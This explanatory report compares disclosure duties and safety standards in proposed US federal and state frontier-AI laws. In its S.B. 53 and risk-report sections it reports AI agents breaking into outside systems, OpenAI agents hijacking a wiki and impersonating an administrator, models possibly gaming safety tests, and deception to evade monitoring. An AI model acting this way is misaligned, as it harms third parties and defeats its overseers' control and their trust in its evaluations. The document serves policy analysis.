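# Mandatory transparency versus mandatory safety standards in proposed US federal AI legislation

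## Disclosure duties, safety standards and the rules between them

Mandatory transparency and mandatory safety standards are two approaches to regulating the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A transparency law requires a company to publish or report how it handles the risk of a disaster, but lets the company decide how safe its models must be. Under a safety-standards law, the government makes some or all of that decision. The United States has no general federal law of either kind for these models. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed several, while California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws.

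Sponsors and critics use the two labels loosely. Many of the bills combine elements of both, and two bills with the same label can impose very different obligations on a company. It helps to ask who decides whether a model is safe enough under each bill, and what a company must do wrong before the government can penalize it.

### Which models and which risks

The bills cover *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, which is 10^26 in most of the bills. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. Most bills put heavier duties on larger developers, defined by revenue or spending. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill that combines published safety plans with licensed outside verifiers, counts operations from later fine-tuning toward the total, along with those from the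 original training run.

Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The European Union applies its heaviest duties from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The count of three is probably low because it depends on outsiders' estimates and leaves out Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House a month earlier.

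The test's weakness is that computation is only a proxy for danger. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made this objection in 2024 when he vetoed S.B. 1047, an earlier and stricter state bill, warning that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. European regulators can designate a model that falls below their threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official raise its threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a dangerous model below the threshold would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

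*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow meaning in these bills. In the FRONTIER Act it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways:

- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
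- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage under the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes discrimination, mass manipulation and lost jobs, though the EU's code of practice for AI developers covers manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Because the definition is based on risk, a catastrophic risk can exist, and create legal duties for the developer, before anyone is harmed.

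### From voluntary guidance to pre-release approval

At least six other kinds of rule fall between a government pamphlet and a government veto. Several depend on a *safety framework*, a developer's own written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The table lists the rules roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | Who decides what is safe enough | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
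| Voluntary guidance | The developer | Nothing |
| Duty to publish | The developer | Silence, lateness or a false statement |
| Duty to follow one's own published plan | The developer, when it writes the plan | Departing from the plan |
| Compliance audit | Still the developer; an outsider compares its conduct with its plan | Refusing or obstructing the audit |
| Adequacy assessment | An outside assessor, using a benchmark in the law | Refusing the assessment; ignoring its findings, if the law makes them binding |
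| Duty of care | A court, usually afterward | Taking less than reasonable precautions |
| Government-set standard | Congress or an agency, in advance and for every developer | Missing the standard |
| Pre-release approval | An agency, one model at a time | Releasing without clearance |

A hypothetical case shows how much these rules differ. A developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its testers gave volunteers with no laboratory training a set of written problems about making a biological weapon. Those with web search solved a fifth of the problems, and those with the model solved three-fifths. The company has built a filter to block such questions, but a team it hired to break the filter did so in two days.

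Under *voluntary guidance*, the developer can release the model on schedule. The guidance might recommend letting government scientists test it first, but a company could decline without breaking the law. CSIS lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as having agreed to such testing.

A *duty to publish* would make the developer disclose the test results, but the release could still go ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish its report on a new model before or at release, so outsiders might learn of the three-fifths figure only on the day the model reached the public. The developer could also black out details to protect public safety, which could mean much of the report in a case about biological weapons. The remaining check would be pressure from customers, journalists and legislators.

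If the developer must also *follow its own published plan*, the legality of the release depends on the plan's wording. The release would be illegal if the plan ruled out releasing any model that doubles novices' success unless the filter survives a week of expert attack. It would be lawful if the plan said only that senior staff would weigh the results. The developer might also rewrite the plan, and the FRONTIER Act allows it 30 days after a material change to publish its reasons. A company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones, so a law meant to improve safety would give companies a reason to avoid precise commitments.

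A *compliance audit* brings in an outsider to check whether the company ran the tests it promised and held back the release when its plan required it to. Judging whether the tests are sufficient, such as whether a week of attack testing is long enough, is outside the auditor's role and requires an *adequacy assessment*. Several bills assign this assessment to an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body with a government license. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, makes the same distinction. It says the auditor certifies that a company complies with its framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework would be adequate if the company followed it. Most of these checks would be new legal duties. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, described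 safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they had picked.

The FRONTIER Act's benchmark for assessors is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In the invented case, someone would have to weigh the model's value to vaccine research, for example, against a small chance of an epidemic. The bill leaves the method largely to the assessor's own plan, which the Commerce Department must approve. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that an earlier draft by the same lead sponsors did not oblige developers to carry out their auditors' recommendations. Under that draft, the company in the invented case could have read that its filter was too weak and released the model anyway.

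A *duty of care* requires a developer to take reasonable precautions but doesn't list them. The developer's lawyers must guess how a judge or jury would later view a company that knew its filter had failed in two days. The company's own test results would be the first evidence used against it, which gives it a strong reason to fix the filter but perhaps also makes it less willing to run such tests at all.

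A *government-set standard* specifies what developers must achieve. If an agency had ruled that filters must withstand two weeks of attack by qualified experts, a developer whose filter failed that test would have to strengthen it, remove the dangerous knowledge from the model or postpone the release, whatever its own plan allowed. Once it met the standard, it could release the model without asking permission. *Pre-release approval* adds a requirement to get permission. The company submits the model and waits, and releasing it early is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. The Trump administration considered something close to this in 2026, after Mythos, when the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models "after they've been proven safe." The executive order that followed in June made participation voluntary.

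An *emergency order* is a temporary government order to restrict or stop a model that poses an immediate danger. It can accompany any of these rules. In the invented case, the government could issue one if the filter failed after release.

The ranking is rough. A strict plan that a developer must follow can be more demanding than a lax government standard, and an assessment that the developer has no duty to act on may affect its conduct less than a duty of care backed by large damages.

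### Techniques, results and plans

Some government-set standards prescribe a technique. For example, a rule might require the invented developer to remove certain virology papers from its training data. Such a rule is easy to check, but it goes out of date as soon as someone finds a better method or a way around the old one.

Other rules prescribe a result and leave the method to the company, as in car safety. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. A carmaker can meet a limit on the force that reaches the dummy's chest with whatever belt or airbag it likes. It is hard to find an equivalent of the dummy for AI. If a model solves three-fifths of a set of written problems, that is some evidence that a novice could use it to build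 a weapon, but it is not a direct test of whether one could.

A standard can also require a company to identify its hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow that plan. Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation, and it overlaps with disclosure. A duty to publish a safety framework resembles a disclosure duty, but the developer is bound by safety rules whose substance it wrote itself if the law also lists what the framework must contain and punishes departures from it.

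The FRONTIER Act shows how little wording separates a disclosure duty from a safety standard. A framework must describe the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer," which lets the company choose the numbers. But the bill also directs a Commerce Department official to issue regulations with minimum requirements for frameworks. A regulation requiring every framework to state some threshold for help with biological weapons would be close to pure disclosure. If it also capped that threshold at a doubling of novices' success, it would in effect be a result standard. The bill's text arguably supports either version. Its Democratic lead sponsor evidently expects something modest, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking power "narrow," but a summary does not bind an agency or a court.

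### Floors and ceilings

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also displace all state rules on a subject. Lawyers call this *preemption*. A federal *floor* sets minimum duties but allows stricter state rules, while a federal *ceiling* displaces them.

For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, would have given them 15 days in most cases. If Congress enacted the 15-day deadline as a floor, New York's 72-hour deadline would remain in force. If Congress enacted it as a ceiling, it would replace New York's deadline and give developers there more time to report than they have now.

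The choice between disclosure and standards therefore matters more under a federal ceiling. Someone who thinks disclosure is too weak can accept it as a federal floor, because states remain free to add to it. Under a ceiling, that person may consider the same duties worse than no federal law. Ceilings also vary in scope. One that covers only rules on developing a model leaves states free to regulate how businesses use it, though many state laws do not clearly separate the two.

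### CAISI

Any rule above voluntary guidance needs someone in government to receive the reports, license the assessors or write the standards. The usual candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" (MeriTalk). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an order of September 29, 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Bills from before that change use the older name.

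The U.S. Department of Commerce lists CAISI's tasks as helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. No statute sets out these duties. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, and that the administration had largely bypassed it that June when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models.

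An office that no statute establishes is also easy to change. The White House removed one CAISI director in April 2026, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, leaving NIST's director as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that by November CAISI's staff were reporting informally to the White House. Critics in that story feared political interference with CAISI's findings, while other people thought that being closer to the president might bring the office more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

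Two bills would give CAISI a basis in law without making it a regulator. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and otherwise let the office continue its current work. The Senate bill, as described in the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), includes only voluntary guidelines and standards. Congress would have to explicitly grant CAISI the power to issue rules that developers must obey.

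### How a bill becomes law

A new bill goes first to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject, and most bills die there. The Speaker of the House referred the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and then to Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee has the main claim to jurisdiction over AI. Jurisdiction affects what sponsors put in their bills. The Science Committee oversees NIST and can handle provisions on CAISI's budget and duties, but a bill with preemption or penalties for companies also goes to Energy and Commerce.

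A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the House, but in the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate and reach a final vote. Neither party has 60 seats, so a federal AI law needs support from both. Budget bills can pass without 60 votes through a procedure called reconciliation, and in 2025 Republicans tried to use one to block state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1.

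Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the President, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. President Trump's position therefore affects every negotiation, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a light federal framework that would displace state AI laws. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then must be reintroduced.

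## The argument for disclosure first, and California's law as its test

People who want Congress to begin with disclosure mostly accept that safety standards may follow. They argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good technical rules for frontier models, and that requiring companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk would provide that knowledge at low cost. California has been trying this approach since January 1, 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, S.B. 53, took effect.

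### The case for starting with disclosure

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the best-known corporate version of the argument in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025. The paper proposed that large developers publish a safety framework and a system card, which describes a model and its safety test results. PPC Land (2025) reported suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The proposal left technical standards out of the law. Anthropic called rigid government standards counterproductive because evaluation methods "become outdated within months" (quoted in Axios, 2025).

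Anthropic's experience with its own tests has since confirmed this. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by the summer of 2026 models scored so high on the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. If a 2025 statute had set a pass mark on such tests, regulators would have learned little from it a year later. An agency that can revise its tests could avoid some of this problem, so the argument is stronger against rules fixed by Congress than against standards in general.

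People outside the companies also worry that the science is immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and considers even that description generous. Companies report scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training merely taught the models to game those tests. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra is asking for more than Anthropic proposed, since a company can publish a safety framework without publishing the evidence an outsider would need to judge it.

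California's expert group wanted evidence too. Governor Newsom commissioned its work when he vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, and Inside Global Tech (2025) dates the final text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), to June 17, 2025. The California Governor's Office (2025) said the group had taken public comments on a March draft and weighed transparency against security risks. The group's motto was "trust but verify." It found gaps in what developers disclose, including about their training data and internal safety evaluations, according to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The group drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, whose companies knew a good deal about their product's harm before the public did.

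That history is a reason to require early disclosure. But the group also recommended adversarial testing, third-party audits and the reporting of harmful events. A law that requires only the companies' own statements leaves most of the verification undone.

Disclosure is also fairly cheap. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that S.B. 53 covers five to eight companies and notes that much of it codifies what the major ones already claimed to do. Some venture capital investors still feared that the costs would spread to smaller firms. A law that is cheap because companies already do what it requires may also change little.

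Supporters answer that the law stops companies from backing out of voluntary promises when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that under S.B. 53 such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly." Companies can still abandon them openly. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized the company for giving up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces and summarizes the exchange.

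Anthropic no longer makes the 2025 argument in its original form. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the speed of AI progress and concludes that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient." The company then drafted its own federal bill in 2026. This change of mind does not refute the case for starting with disclosure, but it suggests that disclosure alone was enough only for a short time.

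Members of Congress proposed disclosure bills before the states passed their laws, but with different concerns, since the emphasis on catastrophic risk came largely from California. In November 2023, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, with several colleagues, proposed transparency reports for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The next month, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have had the Federal Trade Commission set rules for what developers reveal about training data and how their models work. In 2024, Representative Adam Schiff proposed that developers notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data. Congress passed none of these bills.

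### From S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. S.B. 1047 would have required developers of models costing over $100 million in computation to take reasonable care against critical harms, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and undergo yearly outside audits. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. European officials had never considered some of these ideas, and experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

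After the veto, Wiener wrote a new bill, S.B. 53, based on disclosure. It has no shutdown requirement, no rules for computing clusters, no general duty of care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 but removed it before final passage. They also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general propose extending the law to smaller developers. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

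Anthropic endorsed the final version, and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it. Amodei has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. If so, the final text reflects what the companies and legislators would accept as a group, and it is weak evidence of what any single developer could have accepted.

### What S.B. 53 requires

The law applies its heaviest duties only to *large frontier developers*, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risk, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it would respond to an incident. The company sets its own risk thresholds. It may change the framework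 if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Internal use matters because a company may run a powerful model for months before selling it.

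Developers report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, is narrow. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, if someone dies or suffers injury as a result;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
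- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A model that breaks into a stranger's computers and hurts nobody could therefore fall outside the reporting duty altogether.

The law protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for doing so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish required documents, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A court can judge whether a developer kept its promises and told the truth, but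 S.B. 53 gives it no basis for penalizing a company that kept a weak promise. Brookings therefore overstates the law's effect when it writes that the law turns debates about safety into a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate.

So the "transparency" label is only partly right, because S.B. 53 also binds developers to their own published plans.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but New York added an oversight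 office within its Department of Financial Services. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no record yet.

Illinois's S.B. 315, approved in 2026, requires outside evaluation, which the other two states gave up. The comparison below draws mainly on the CSIS analysis.

| | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | S.B. 53 | RAISE Act | S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
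| Outside evaluation or audit | Required | Optional; developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional; developer must disclose whether it used one | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

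Compulsory audits were removed from two of the three enacted laws because of industry opposition. Illinois still passed them, though by then California and New York had settled most of the other terms.

### What the California law has produced

Companies have published frameworks, but most of the large ones already had something similar. Anthropic cited existing policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft in its 2025 proposal. Earlier voluntary disclosure was uneven in quality. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. S.B. 53 made publication compulsory, including for firms that had lagged behind.

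The law may also have made companies' promises less ambitious. Two weeks before S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin objected that the framework was weaker than the policy and contained no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Amodei again cited flexibility. Whatever the motive, keeping two documents lets a company put its most ambitious commitments in the voluntary one, which carries no fines.

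In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation that a company had violated S.B. 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework tied that rating to safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and the Midas Project said these were missing. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only when high cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. The watchdog would have had nothing to compare the release with if OpenAI had not published a framework, but the company also got to explain what its own promise meant.

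No court appears to have imposed a penalty under S.B. 53 so far, but California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by the company's agents that July. A later section covers that case.

Almost no official information about incidents is public, because the Office of Emergency Services keeps individual reports confidential and the law does not require its first anonymized summary until 2027. The public has learned about incidents mainly from companies or outsiders who chose to disclose them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

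Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find the three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, that the search missed. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In this case, preparing for an outside check uncovered an incident that the company's own disclosure effort had not. Since Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries, S.B. 53 probably did not require it to report any of the four.

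OpenAI was slower in a comparable case. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks, at one point imitating an administrator's account. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the episode became public in September 2026. If that is right, the delay was due as much to the law's definition of an incident as to the company's lack of candor.

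### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed disclosure of 2026 went far beyond what S.B. 53 required. In August, under its own voluntary policy, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk that models pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low." It also admitted that for eleven months it had missed a gap in the classifiers that catch requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing much that it could have withheld, including a case of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

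METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July, but for a different reason. They put most weight on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

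The internal version contained examples, left out of the public one, that led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read all 186 pages would therefore have formed too favorable a view of one of the main safeguards. To its credit, Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, so the public learned of the discrepancy only because the company allowed it.

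For a second pair of reviews, on November 5, METR had deeper access but faced more redaction. The reviews examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research could bring dangerous abilities before safeguards are ready. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

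Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The public statement was accurate about the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty, which is what a regulator would most have wanted to know.

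The reviews offer some evidence that scrutiny improves disclosure over time. In May, after criticizing the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public text along lines the two had discussed. But METR got its access by agreement, and S.B. 53 gives no outsider a right to the unredacted version. The redactions also suggest a limit to public disclosure that better drafting would not remove. If evidence about how fast AI research is accelerating would help rivals accelerate, publishing it could add to the danger it documents. Only someone with confidential access can check evidence withheld for this reason.

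### When disclosure reveals a danger

The usual objection to a disclosure law is that a company can reveal a danger and carry on regardless. Anthropic's August report is a mild example. It disclosed a higher risk rating and an eleven-month gap in a weapons filter, but neither fact alone would have allowed California to restrict a model. The state could act only if the gap broke a promise in the company's framework or if the company had lied about it.

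Defenders reply that pressure from customers, employees and legislators can still change a company's conduct, and there is some evidence for this. Cotra notes that after the misalignment incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Publicity may have contributed, but the companies also had their own reasons to stop their models from breaking into other people's computers, and no one knows what they would have done if the incidents had stayed private.

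The reply is weakest when harm can happen quickly. Legislators can use what they learn this year to write rules that take effect in two years, but a model can spread in days. The reply is also weaker when the people at risk aren't customers, since the customers who might leave have less reason to do so. Disclosure has time to work if most dangers build slowly and show up first as small incidents, but not if the first clear sign is a disaster.

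### The First Amendment

People who want less regulation raise a different objection. Requiring a company to publish a safety framework compels speech, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. Courts usually require the government to show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a much easier test to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a business's own services. It refused to extend that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where California had made pregnancy centers post notices about state-funded services that included abortion.

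Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are more worrying for S.B. 53. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on the risk of their services exposing children to harmful content. The next month, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Both laws required companies to give opinions on contested subjects, and a safety framework also contains opinions, such as a judgment of how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon.

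Supporters of disclosure can argue that those cases were about which speech a platform should allow, whereas S.B. 53 requires disclosures about a product's hazards. Later rulings leave that argument open. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked, during an appeal, a California law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but it let a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions proceed. In March 2026 a federal judge refused a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. No court appears to have ruled on S.B. 53 itself.

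Congress could reduce the legal risk by asking only for facts, such as test scores and incident dates, and not for judgments. But the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration figure was about a judgment: whether 1.97, with wide uncertainty around it, should count as less than two. A disclosure law limited to uncontroversial facts would be safer in court, and the public would learn less from it. The objection is also weaker against a rule requiring a particular safeguard in a model, because such a rule governs what a company does and need not make it publish anything.

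## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: federal testing before release

METR saw Anthropic's unpublished evidence only because Anthropic agreed to show it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would let the federal government demand that kind of evidence from any frontier developer, along with the model itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. It would assign the testing to the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and would give CAISI no role.

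### Who must take part

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Changing the threshold would therefore be about as hard as passing any other law.

The bill applies regardless of a developer's revenue. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce, including a company that has only taken steps to begin a training run. A small firm that adapts someone else's very large open model could have the same duties as the company that trained it.

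Each developer would have to take part in the department's testing program and, on request, hand over any materials the program needs. These may include the model's code, training data, weights and design details, and the software that runs it. The press release *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) promised "real transparency," but the bill would have developers disclose these materials to the department and, unlike S.B. 53, does not require anyone to publish anything.

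### How the testing would work

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. It would then run standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to cause an *adverse AI incident*. This term covers much more than catastrophic risk does in the FRONTIER Act, and it has no minimum for deaths or dollar damage. It includes loss of control, the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns a system into a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also includes "scheming," in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.

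Some of the definitions are very loose. Loss of control includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, so a chatbot that replied in English when its operator had specified French would qualify. The looseness matters less because the list sets what testers measure and does not expose a company to penalties when an incident occurs.

The department's red teams, experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors. Their methods would have to match or exceed those that people are likely to use to get around a model's safeguards. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by outsiders. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified, and recommend ways to contain or reduce those risks.

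### Tested, but not required to pass

The bill would prohibit anyone from releasing a covered system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)," which contains only the duties to participate and to hand over materials. The text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet. Press accounts have often been unclear about what a developer must do before release. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would bar a model from the market until it met "required safety criteria."

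The bill would require developers to submit a model for federal testing before release, but it would not require the model to pass. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose biological-weapons filter failed in two days, sends its weights to the department, and federal testers break the filter in an afternoon. The company could lawfully release the model the morning after receiving their report.

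The bill does not define "participate," however, so the department could decide that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished. Release would then depend on the department's schedule, though still not on its opinion of the model. A developer could argue that the program only has to "offer" testing, so enrolling and answering requests is enough. The ban on release also has no start date, so it would apparently apply from enactment, up to 90 days before there was a program to join.

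A developer that released a model without taking part in the testing program would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The same fine would apply to a developer that refused to cooperate over a model it had not released. The bill sets no maximum, whereas S.B. 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose nearly three-quarters of it to a year of minimum fines. The largest developers could absorb the fines much more easily, and the bill gives no guidance on when a fine should exceed the minimum.

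### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, then update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. It would also have to include ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and an assessment of whether oversight needs more money or a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

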